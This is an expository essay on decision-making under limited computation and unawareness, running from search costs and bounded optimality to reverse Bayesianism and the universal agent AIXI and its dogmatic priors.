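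The buyer can adjust in the same way. Suppose the buyer starts with a limit of 0.10, raises it by 0.10 after each refusal, and considers only the latest quote. If prices are spread between 0 and 1, this costs about 0.256 on average, which is respectable for a buyer who knows nothing about them. If prices lie between 0.4 and 0.6, it costs 0.585. A buyer who knew the range would have paid 0.489, and one who took the first quote would have paid 0.52. The adjusting buyer always buys eventually, but can waste effort collecting quotes while the limit is still below the lowest price.

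*Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a buyer who learns about prices while searching. Such a buyer may have no single cut-off price, because it can be sensible to accept one price and reject a lower one. Suppose the buyer thinks that either prices are spread between 0 and 1, or the law fixes every price at 0.6. A first quote of 0.6 makes it almost certain that the price is fixed, so the buyer pays it. A first quote of 0.4 shows that prices vary, so the buyer refuses it and keeps looking for 0.20 or less.

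In *Delegated search with hidden information and no monetary transfers*, Bajoori and Wirtz (2022) consider a client who sets a maximum price for an expert buyer who knows the market. Each time the buyer fails to meet this limit, the client becomes more convinced that prices are high and can raise it. Raising the limit this way is no better than searching alone, but the client may be able to do better by using what the buyer knows.

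### Deciding how long to think

The vendor with the notebook of barometer readings, by contrast, already had all the evidence and only had to do the counting. Suppose the count would take an evening. The vendor could first estimate how likely the count is to change tomorrow's stock, and how much that change would be worth. But this estimate might take half an hour, and the vendor could first ask whether it is worth that time. Each decision about whether to think requires more thinking. If the vendor stops at some level and acts, nothing shows that this was the best place to stop.

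One could treat the time and effort of computation as a loss and calculate when to stop computing, much as Stigler calculated when to stop collecting price quotes. Simon accepted that this is formally possible but regarded the result as satisficing, because he thought the main task was to devise a procedure that someone can carry out. The statistician I. J. Good was more hopeful. In 1971 he called the usual standard "type I rationality" and proposed a type II, the maximisation of expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs".

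Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, explain why type II rationality is hard to make precise. They imagine one machine that examines chess positions and a second that chooses which positions the first examines. Given a time limit for each move, a type II agent examines whichever positions lead it to the best move it could have found in that time. But working out which positions those are can take the second machine more computation than choosing the move. If the second machine's time also counts, a third has to manage it. I. J. Good suggested a fairly simple shortcut for chess, but it is far from optimal, and we cannot justify an agent's use of it if we judge each decision separately.

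### Optimising over programs

Russell and Subramanian proposed asking which program is best, instead of which action or computation is best. A designer chooses the program once, and the agent then runs it without having to justify each step.

Let *M* be a machine, and let *L*ₘ be the set of programs it can run. Let **E** be the set of environments the agent may face, with a probability for each. *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the expected utility of what happens when *M* runs program *l* in an environment drawn from **E**. A program has bounded optimality if it is the best that can run on that machine in those environments:

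*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all *l* in *L*ₘ.

The definition has no separate penalty for time spent computing, because *V* already depends on what happens in the world while the machine computes. For example, a chess program that needs a thousand years to find the perfect move loses on time. Since the machine can run only finitely many programs, at least one of them must be the best, so it is possible to meet the standard. But finding that program is hard, because the number of different programs that could fit in eight megabytes of memory has about twenty million digits. Russell and Subramanian admitted that they could not yet identify the best chess program, and studied programs for sorting mail instead.

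Their sorter reads the postcode on an envelope and sends it to a bin before the next one arrives. They first illustrate the calculation with three procedures, A, B and C. A procedure's quality is the expected reward for acting on its answer. A takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine then acts on the answer from the highest-quality procedure it has finished.

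A program that runs A, B and C in turn finishes A at 2 seconds and B at 7. It never finishes C, which would need until 14 seconds. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so the program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Program | Value |
|---|---|
| A only | 0.16 |
| B only | 0.25 |
| C only | 0.21 |
| A, then B | 0.25 |
| A, then C | 0.21 |

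The most accurate procedure is not the best one to run, because too often it hasn't finished when the answer is needed. Running A before B does no better here than running B alone, since the benefit of an early answer exactly offsets the delay to B. Running procedures in sequence did help in a simulated letter sorter with 40 neural networks of different speeds. When letters arrived at about six a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrivals became less regular, because it usually has some answer ready when a letter comes early.

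A small change to the machine can change which program is best, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let *V*\*(*l*, *M*, *n*) be the worst result that *l* produces on *M* in any environment of complexity *n*. Program *l* meets the standard if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every *n* > *n*₀,

*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*),

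where *kM* is a machine *k* times as fast. In other words, the program is on the right lines if a faster machine is all it needs to match any rival on hard problems. This allows a neat construction for unknown deadlines. The machine runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. The last program it needs has a slot less than twice as long as the real deadline, and all the slots up to that point add up to less than twice the last one. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for not knowing the deadline.

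Bounded optimality ends the agent's regress by making the designer do the optimisation. The designer must search through the programs and state how likely each environment is. A mail sorter designed for a letter every ten seconds may perform poorly if one arrives every five. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, it is uncontroversial that agents have limits but controversial whether those limits change what rationality requires. Someone could hold that perfect optimisation remains the standard and that limited agents merely have an excuse for falling short. An engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because no program that runs in time would meet that standard.

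Limits also affect what happens when agents interact. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who choose at random are in equilibrium. If each can only play the same move every time, there is no equilibrium, because whoever fails to win would do better with another move. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2004) examines when limits destroy equilibria. Limits can also help players cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, though both would be better off cooperating. If unlimited players know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium is to betray each other in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that players with limited memory also have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. Neither result could be derived by treating limited agents as slightly less efficient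 versions of perfect optimisers.

### Can costs explain anything?

In 2020, the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a similar approach to studying the human mind, which they called resource-rational analysis. The researcher describes the problem that people face, lists the procedures their minds could use and how much time and computation each takes, works out which procedure best balances results against the resources used, and compares it with what people do. If people do something different, the researcher revises the assumptions. Under this approach, an apparent bias may turn out to be a good use of limited time and computation.

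An older experiment Simon described shows how such an explanation works. People saw a random sequence of two symbols, 70 per cent of them X, and received a reward each time they correctly predicted the next symbol. They would have been right 70 per cent of the time by always predicting X. Almost nobody did this, and the only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists at the RAND Corporation. The others predicted X about 70 per cent of the time, so they were right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

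Suppose that people predict by recalling past symbols at random and going with the majority. Someone who recalls one symbol says X 70 per cent of the time, as in the experiment, and is right 58 per cent of the time. Someone who recalls three is right about 61.4 per cent of the time. If a correct answer earns a penny, the two extra recollections add about 0.034 pence on average. If each costs 0.02 pence, they are not worth making, and the failure to maximise looks like a reasonable way to save effort.

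Critics complain that an analyst can make any behaviour optimal in this way by choosing the right penalties for effort. The complaint applies to this explanation as it stands, because 0.02 was chosen to give the right answer. The list of procedures is open to the same objection. Once a person has noticed that X is the more common symbol, always saying X takes even less effort than recalling one symbol, so the explanation works only if the list omits that procedure. Simon thought that people treated the sequence as if it had a pattern and tried to extend it. This habit would be sensible in a world full of patterns, but defending it that way lets the analyst choose the world as well as the penalties.

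The difficulty grows when experiments find opposite errors. Simon reported that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's subjects ignored how reliable new evidence was and seemed to disregard the initial probabilities, while Ward Edwards had reviewed many experiments in which people changed their initial estimates too little. An analyst can explain both results by assuming that remembering the old estimate takes a lot of effort in the first case and revising it takes a lot of effort in the second, but these assumptions are chosen after the fact and don't predict either result.

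Researchers can test a resource-rational explanation by estimating the costs in one experiment and using them to predict behaviour in another. If each recollection costs 0.02 pence, then raising the reward to ten pence should lead people to recall fifteen symbols and be right 68 per cent of the time. If they are still right only 58 per cent of the time, the explanation fails, unless the researcher changes the costs again. Resource-rational analysis is therefore no less testable than expected utility theory, which can also fit almost any single choice if the utilities are adjusted. Both theories become informative when the same costs or utilities have to account for many choices.

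### When simple rules win

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can be more accurate than an attempt to optimise, even when thinking takes no effort, if the sample is small and the rule suits the environment. A method that estimates many quantities also fits chance features of the sample, which then distort its predictions. Gigerenzer therefore rejects the premise, usually shared by resource-rational analysis and its critics, that people who use simple rules give up accuracy to save effort.

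For example, suppose the street vendor works at the station and at the harbour and wants to know the average daily sales at each. The true averages are 52 at the station and 48 at the harbour, and daily sales at each place have a standard deviation of 10. The vendor can estimate each average from that place's records, or use one overall average for both.

| Days of records at each place | Mean squared error, separate averages | Mean squared error, one average |
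|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 14 |
| 25 | 4 | 6 |

With five days of records, the cruder rule is clearly better, although it is certain to be wrong about both places. Its built-in error adds only 4, while pooling the records cuts the error due to chance from 20 to 10. The separate averages become more accurate only after the twelfth day.

A perfect optimiser would do no worse than the simple rule. A vendor who knew from long experience how much such places typically differ would start from the overall average and move two sevenths of the way towards each place's own average, which reduces the error after five days to about 12.9. The calculation therefore counts against treating estimates from a small sample as facts, not against maximising expected utility with well-founded probabilities. Gigerenzer's side can fairly ask where a vendor with five days of records would get such probabilities. But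 the vendor also needs some knowledge of the two places to know that the simple rule is suitable, since it would do badly if the averages were 80 and 20.

### What fast procedures can guarantee

Simon argued mainly from observation that people can't compute the best choice. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, proves a related result for every computer. The decision maker in this model knows how the forecast is produced, and may even know the forecaster's whole program, but has no table of how likely each forecast is in each kind of weather. A procedure counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Under a standard conjecture in computer science, no fast procedure always picks the best action given the forecast, unless one action is best in every kind of weather and the forecast is therefore unnecessary.

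Even an approximately best choice can be hard to compute. In the vendor's original table, umbrellas earn 100 in rain and 20 in the dry, and sunglasses earn 10 and 60. A vendor who always stocks umbrellas gets at least a third of the best expected takings after any message, because umbrellas earn more than sunglasses in rain and a third as much in the dry. Liu's second theorem implies that, assuming the conjecture that P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic procedure can guarantee more than a third after every message from every possible forecaster, even if the forecaster has only two messages to send.

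These results concern the worst case. The proofs construct forecasters whose messages hide the answers to very hard problems, which the weather service has no reason to do. Liu also gives a method that works when the number of possible messages is limited and the vendor can accept a small risk of a bad choice. The vendor runs the forecaster's program many times for each kind of weather, counts how often it produces each message, and uses the counts in place of the missing table. So the theorems rule out a method that finds the optimal choice quickly in every case, but they don't rule out methods that work on the problems people usually meet.

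*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) compares agents across many limits on work at once. It uses "grasp" for the performance a system can reach within each limit, given a fixed amount of outside information. A system with little grasp may still succeed by "grind", which means doing a lot of work. An expert chess player sees almost at once what a novice has to calculate, so the expert has more grasp of the position even if both find the same move. Stored results can also replace later work. A chess program with a table of solved endgames can look up moves that would otherwise take a long search, but someone first had to compute the table. Whether that was worth doing depends on how many such endgames the program plays.

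## Possibilities the agent has never thought of

The street vendor who arrived one morning to find the street closed had no column for that in the table, and a faster computer would not have added one. The vendor could have added a column for "something else" in advance, but would not have known what earnings to put in it. Suppose that column gets a probability of 0.1, and the vendor divides the other 0.9 between rain and dry weather as before. Those two columns then contribute 39.6 to the average for umbrellas and 40.5 to the average for sunglasses, so the vendor should stock umbrellas if they would earn over 9 more than sunglasses whenever something else happens. The vendor cannot tell whether they would, because "something else" covers possibilities the vendor has never thought of. In a closed street both stocks earn nothing, while a film crew that needs fifty umbrellas would make umbrellas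 very profitable.

### Small worlds

Savage did not claim that his theory could deal with such cases. He meant it for small worlds, where a person can examine in advance every situation they might face. He summed up his approach in the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposite in "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by his son, quotes Savage's admission that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan even a picnic, or to play chess, by the first proverb.

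In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) explains the restriction by describing how people make their beliefs consistent. They start from gut feelings, imagine what they would believe after each piece of news that might arrive, and revise their beliefs wherever they clash. Savage similarly revised his answers to a puzzle set by the economist Maurice Allais when someone pointed out that they were inconsistent. A person who has considered all possible news has no reason to depart from the beliefs they planned to hold when some of it arrives. But a person who receives news they had never considered has good reason to think again, and their new beliefs need not agree with Bayes's rule. Binmore compares economists who regard Bayes's rule as the whole of rational learning to people who apply flat geometry to a round earth.

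In Savage's chess example, the rules determine every possible game, so the list of possibilities is complete but far too long to work through. Binmore even counts games as small worlds almost by definition. In Savage's picnic example, things can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed. More computing power would help with chess but would not complete the list for the picnic.

### Odds that nobody knows

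Frank Knight drew a different distinction, between risk and uncertainty. He called a hazard a risk if people can measure its probability, either by reasoning, as with dice, or by counting past cases. Champagne makers, for example, know roughly what share of their bottles will burst. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that there are no similar cases to count, such as a manufacturer's decision to enlarge a factory. Savage's theorem seems to remove this distinction, because an agent who meets his conditions acts as if it had a probability for everything. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described choices that suggest many people do not meet those conditions.

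An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball, and each bet pays as follows:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. An expected-utility maximiser would prefer A to B only if it thought red more probable than black, and D to C only if it thought the reverse, so no single set of probabilities fits both choices. These choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since A and B pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do C and D.

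In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule called maxmin that permits this pattern. Their agent has a set of probabilities instead of a single one. It works out the lowest expected utility each option could have, then picks the option for which this is highest. If the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, A scores 33.3 and B scores 0, while C scores 33.3 and D scores 66.7. A vendor who thinks the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.5 gives umbrellas a score of 36 and sunglasses 35, so the vendor stocks umbrellas. With a single probability of 0.3, the vendor would have stocked sunglasses.

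This rule suits Knight's manufacturer, who can't honestly state a single probability of success. It does not help with unawareness, because the agent still needs a complete list of states. Ellsberg's subjects do not know how many balls are black, but they know that the ball drawn will be red, black or yellow. Neither a maxmin agent nor Savage's agent has allowed for a blue ball.

### Why one list of states is not enough

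Economists might hope to put the closed street in their own model and simply add that the vendor has not thought of it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that the usual kind of model does not allow this. Such a model has one set of states for everybody. An event, such as "the street is closed", is the set of states in which it is true, and "the vendor knows that the street is closed" is another such set. Dekel and colleagues required three things of unawareness:

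- People who are unaware of an event do not know that it has happened, and do not know that they do not know.
- Nobody knows that they are unaware of a particular event, though they may know that there is something they have missed.
- People who are unaware of an event are also unaware of being unaware of it.

Economists usually also assume that an agent knows whatever is true in every state. Suppose the vendor is unaware of the closure, and call this unawareness the blind spot. The vendor is unaware of the blind spot too, and so does not know that they do not know about it. But nobody can know about their own blind spot, so "the vendor does not know about the blind spot" is true in every state. The vendor must therefore know that they do not know about it, which contradicts the earlier step. So the vendor cannot be unaware of the closure, and the same argument applies to anything else.

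In symbols, let Ω be the set of all states, *U*(*E*) the states in which the agent is unaware of *E*, *K*(*E*) the states in which the agent knows *E*, and ¬ "the states not in". Then

*U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) = ¬*K*(Ω) = ∅.

Economists can't model unawareness adequately by dropping only the assumption that agents know whatever is true in every state. If agents still know everything that follows from something they know, then an agent who is unaware of one event knows nothing.

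Dekel and colleagues attributed the problem to these models using the same states as both the economist's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If the vendor has never thought of closures, "the street is closed" should be neither true nor false in the states the vendor imagines. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) introduced a more general model that allows for this, with several sets of states, some described in a richer vocabulary than others. The vendor's set contains only "rain" and "dry". A council official's set has four states, because the street can be open or closed in either kind of weather. The vendor's unawareness of closures cannot be expressed in the vendor's own vocabulary, so the vendor does not have to know anything about it, and the proof no longer works.

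The official in such a model can know that the vendor has never thought of a closure, and can choose whether to mention it. But the economist has to write down the richest set of states, so the model can represent the vendor's unawareness and not the economist's own.

### Making room for a new possibility

Once the vendor hears about road works, the table needs a new column, and the old probabilities must shrink to make room for it. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, work out what happens if the old possibilities keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Suppose a captain sailing west, as Columbus did, gives probability 0.6 to reaching India and 0.4 to having to turn back. Someone then suggests that there may be an unknown continent in the way, and the captain gives this a probability of 0.2. The other 0.8 goes to the old possibilities in the old proportions:

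India: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
turning back: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

Reaching India is still one and a half times as likely as turning back. If the captain later rules out the continent, Bayes's rule divides both probabilities by 0.8 and restores the original 0.6 and 0.4, which explains the name.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences, as Savage derived probabilities. Their main assumption is that a discovery does not change the agent's preference between two options that differ only in the old states. They also construct the list of states instead of taking it as given. A state specifies the result of each available action, so two actions with two possible results give four states. Discovering a third result raises the number to nine, and discovering a third action instead raises it to eight.

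People can also discover that an action they knew about can lead to a result they knew about, even though they had thought that link impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. Reverse Bayesianism covers a doctor who had ruled out this connection and then learns of it, whereas Bayes's rule does not, because it can never raise a probability from zero.

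But the theory doesn't require the captain to give the continent 0.2. A captain who gives it 0.5, leaving 0.3 for India and 0.2 for turning back, follows the rule just as well. Karni and Vierø reply that Savage's theory doesn't fix an agent's starting probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but it means the captain gets no guidance about how probable the one new possibility is.

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that keeping the old ratios is not always rational. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. Suppose you had thought beforehand that they were 20 times as likely to be just friends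 as to be having an affair, and that such a visit was 80 times as likely if they were having an affair than if they were just friends. The odds of an affair are then 4 to 1. Once you allow for parties, the visit may seem only 10 times as likely if they are having an affair, so the odds fall to 1 to 2. The ratio changes because you now see a reason why two people who are just friends might meet in secret.

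Steele and Stefánsson's example from physics works the same way. When Einstein's special theory of relativity replaced nineteenth-century physics, physicists changed their relative confidence in old hypotheses about the speed of light. In their third example, you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and you realise that its language may be easy or difficult. This realisation adds no new outcome. But you think the cinema owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. A thriller therefore seems more likely, relative to a comedy, than it did before.

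A defender of the rule can divide the change into two steps, adding the possibility with the old ratios intact and then revising the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing new happens between the two steps to justify the revision. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the problem differently in response to similar counterexamples by Anna Mahtani. He thinks we need an account of how the set of possibilities changes before we can say how probabilities should extend to it. Steele and Stefánsson do accept reverse Bayesianism where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. The captain therefore has to judge, without help from the rule, whether a continent would make turning back more likely relative to India.

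### Nearly certain and wrong

An agent may also go on learning for years without noticing that a possibility is missing. Suppose the vendor is sure that the daily chance of rain is either 0.2 or 0.7, and considers these equally likely. In fact it is 0.4, so the vendor has a misspecified model. After 100 days, 40 of them wet, the odds in favour of 0.2 are

(0.2/0.7)⁴⁰ × (0.8/0.3)⁶⁰ ≈ 6,200 to 1.

The vendor is now more than 99.9 per cent sure of a false hypothesis, and more data only makes the vendor more certain of it. The vendor stocks sunglasses, which earn 40 a day on average, instead of umbrellas, which would earn 52.

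The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that this happens under fairly general conditions. If the true hypothesis is not on the list, beliefs concentrate on whichever listed hypothesis is closest to it. If the true distribution is *p*, the distance to a hypothesis *q* is

*D*(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)),

where *x* runs over the possible observations. Here the distance is about 0.10 to the hypothesis of 0.2 and 0.19 to the hypothesis of 0.7, and the difference between them determines how fast the vendor becomes certain. The closest hypothesis can still be a poor one. If the chance of rain really were 0.2, the vendor would see 40 or more wet days in 100 less than once in 250,000 attempts. A statistician checking the model against the records would reject it at once, but the vendor only compares it with 0.7, which fits even worse.

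When an agent's choices affect what it observes, its beliefs may never settle. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, describe an agent who repeatedly chooses left or right and believes that one succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. In fact, both succeed 50 per cent of the time. While the agent keeps choosing right, it sees right succeed half the time and becomes convinced that left is better. It then switches to left, which also succeeds half the time, so it eventually switches back. The agent keeps switching forever because it never considers that the two might be equally good.

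### After a surprise, and before one

Halpern and colleagues also model agents who abandon their beliefs. Their agent assigns probabilities to causal models, which are sets of equations describing how some variables depend on others, and acts by setting one of the variables. If it then observes something that every model it believes in rules out, it turns to backup beliefs.

One of their examples is a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. In his causal model, the bounty makes people hunt snakes and the number of snakes falls, so he expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people breed cobras to collect the money, many of the snakes escape, and the actual payoff is −5. His model can't explain this, so he changes his beliefs and withdraws the bounty. Their other example is an imaginary tribe who perform a ritual before dawn every day because they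 believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so they never discover their mistake. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the action that seems best to an agent produces no evidence that would change its beliefs. Both the governor and the tribe are certain of a false model, but only the governor's mistake leads to an action that exposes it.

An agent may also suspect that there are possibilities it has not thought of. Halpern and colleagues represent this with two extra numbers, the chance ξ that an action will lead to a surprise and the value *v*\* of being surprised. If *V* is what the action is worth when nothing surprising happens, its total value is

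ξ*v*\* + (1 − ξ)*V*.

Suppose the vendor's usual pitch is worth 45 and never surprises anyone. A pitch across town is worth 40 if nothing surprising happens, but has a one-in-ten chance of a surprise. If *v*\* is 100, the new pitch is worth 10 + 36 = 46 and the vendor should try it. If *v*\* is 80, it is worth only 44. Karni and Vierø (2016) likewise let an agent assign a probability to discovering unknown consequences and a utility to consequences that it can't describe and that may not exist.

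This brings back the column for "something else", which Steele and Stefánsson doubt makes sense to the agent. To define it as everything not listed, the agent would need some idea of the full set of possibilities, which it lacks. They concede that people have beliefs about many things they can't specify precisely, and they don't rule out such a column. They deny only that rationality has been shown to require one. They also mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which the agent estimates the probability of the unknown from its past experience of limited awareness. A vendor who has met three complete surprises in 300 days might reasonably put the chance of another tomorrow at about 1 per cent. Past surprises are a weaker guide to *v*\*, since the next one may be nothing like them.

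So an agent can, in a sense, assign a single probability to all the possibilities it has never thought of. A vendor can use that probability to decide whether to keep some cash in reserve or whether to spend a day at a new pitch, but not whether to buy more umbrellas, because that depends on what the surprise will be.

### How much of Hayek's discovery this captures

Hayek's brickmaker sells every brick and so never learns that his clay would make excellent drainpipes. He is in a steady state much like that of the tribe. Economists can represent Hayek's idea that competitors know of different opportunities by giving each competitor a different set of states. If each of five bakers has thought of a loaf that the others have not, no baker's set covers all five loaves. Reverse Bayesianism is one account of how the other bakers' beliefs might change when a successful new loaf appears in a rival's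 window.

None of these models explains how an agent first thinks of a new possibility, as the baker does with the loaf. The theorist either lists every possibility at the start or adds some at a chosen moment, then works out how the agent responds. The governor in the cobra example arrives at the true model because Halpern and colleagues made it his backup belief. A real governor would have had to think of snake breeding himself or hear about it from someone else. A high value for *v*\* can justify experimenting, but Kirzner's alert trader notices a profit opportunity without having looked for one or made that calculation.

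Hayek claimed that competition leads to more discoveries than other arrangements would. Economists cannot test this claim with these models alone, because the models take as given how often someone thinks of something new. A test would require knowing how that rate depends on the number of competitors or their freedom to try things. The models can describe what people do with a discovery, but not whether five independent bakers would make more discoveries than one licensed baker.

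## Artificial ideal agents and the ignorance put back into them

A mathematician can define a list of all possible computer programs. If the world behaves like some program, that list covers every way the world could be, including ways nobody has thought of. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter used this idea in 2000 to define AIXI, an ideal artificial agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world except that some program could produce it. AIXI still has unlimited computation, exists outside the world it acts on, and never has to doubt its goal. Other theorists have since tried to drop each of these assumptions.

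### An agent that considers every computable world

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle *k*, AIXI takes an action *a*ₖ, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ, which is a number. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as it can by the last cycle, *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule in one line, which is easier to read in two:

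*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] *W*

*W* = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), over all programs *q* with *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ

The second line contains the agent's beliefs. *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program, and *q* is a program that might be the environment. The length of *q* in bits is ℓ(*q*), and each extra bit halves the program's weight. *W* is the total weight of all programs that would respond to these actions with exactly these observations and rewards.

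For example, suppose the street vendor has seen rain, dry, rain, dry. The dry second day ruled out a 6-bit program for "rain every day". A 10-bit program for "alternate" still fits, and so does a 16-bit program for "alternate for four days, then stay dry for ever". The 10-bit program has 2⁶ = 64 times the weight of the 16-bit one. If they were the only programs left, the probability of rain on the fifth day would be 64/65, or about 98 per cent.

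The first line describes the planning. The square brackets hold the total future reward, each Σ averages over what the agent might see, and each max picks the best action. The Σ and max operators alternate because the agent will see the result of today's action before it chooses tomorrow's. With two actions and two possible results a day, a plan for 30 days must cover 4³⁰ sequences, about a billion billion.

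*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* assumes only that the environment comes from a computable probability distribution. AIXI therefore has no missing columns like the vendor's. From the start, it gives some weight to all programs that produce closed streets or film crews in need of umbrellas.

But AIXI is logically omniscient about programs, meaning it always knows what each one will do. No computer can have this knowledge, because no general method can tell whether a program will ever produce its next output. At best, a computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, or one nearly as good, without being able to tell when it has settled. The formula also leaves out the agent itself. Programs take the agent's actions as inputs, but nothing in the environment can damage, copy or alter the process that chooses those actions.

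Hutter offered AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to aim at, not as something to run. He reports that a cut-down version learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. He and Shane Legg proposed measuring any agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted towards simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents this measure as a formal definition of machine intelligence, and notes that neither it nor AIXI is computable.

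### When the prior decides everything

A world that can be described by a ten-bit program in one programming language may need a thousand-bit program in another, so AIXI's starting probabilities depend on which language its designer picks. This choice matters little for an agent that only predicts, because changing the language changes its total number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

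Their main construction starts with any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. They then build a programming language in which a particular world has a short program. That world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. If the value of a course of action runs from 0 to 1 and the construction's threshold is 0.1, the agent gives the punishing world a probability of 10/11, which leaves 1/11 for all other worlds. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if every other world would reward it perfectly. So the agent keeps doing nothing as long as it expects a value above 0.1 from doing so.

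Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Experience does not correct it, because the punishing world looks exactly like the others until the agent departs from the policy. The tribe that performed a ritual before every dawn was stuck in the same way. An agent with a suitable dogmatic prior can end up guessing the digits in a sequence of zeros and ones correctly only a third of the time, when tossing a coin would be right half the time.

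The choice of language also undermines the measure of intelligence. An AIXI built with one language can score close to the minimum on a test that uses another, and under some languages a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for each one there is an environment that rewards it and punishes its rivals.

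A defender of AIXI can answer that nobody would choose such a strange language. Leike and Hutter agree that these languages are unnatural, but nobody has managed to say which languages are natural. One might require that short programs translate between the chosen language and a standard one. The dogmatic language in the example meets this requirement whenever the policy is simple, because it needs only 4 extra bits to run programs written in the standard language, and a translator in the other direction is then short too. Someone would also still have to choose the standard language. Savage's theory leaves an agent's starting probabilities open too, but Hutter had described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined".

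Leike and Hutter trace the trouble to too little exploration. Because AIXI discounts later rewards, it has to start exploiting what it knows before it knows much, and it learns to predict the results only of the actions it takes. Tor Lattimore designed a variant that explores more, and its performance, averaged over time, approaches the best possible from whatever situation it is in, whichever language its designer uses. However, an agent can meet that standard by falling into a trap where no action makes any difference. To meet it otherwise, Lattimore's agent has to try actions it has good reason to think are extremely harmful or dangerous.

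### Hypotheses that stop predicting

A list of all programs includes many that run for a while and then produce nothing more. Because no algorithm can filter them out, the probabilities AIXI assigns to the possible next observations can add up to less than one. Researchers have usually interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) that interpreting it as total ignorance of what comes next is equally natural.

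The difference can change what the agent should do. In an example adapted from theirs, a safe action pays 1 in every round. A risky action pays 2, but in each round there is a chance of one half that the hypothesis yields no prediction from then on. Rewards in the first round count for 1/2, in the second for 1/4, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If silence means death, always taking the risk is worth

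2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so the agent should play safe. If silence means ignorance, one can consider every way the future might continue and assume the worst, as a maxmin agent does. The worst reward in this environment is 1. The risky policy then gets at least 1 in every round and an extra 1 for as long as the predictions last, which comes to 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so the agent should take the risk.

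When the lowest possible reward is zero, the two readings give the same value, because the worst that can follow is a reward of zero forever, which is how the standard theory already treats death. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance justifies pessimism, and say that one might instead look for a principled way to distribute the missing probability. But they know of no strong argument that the end of a program's output tends to coincide with the agent's death.

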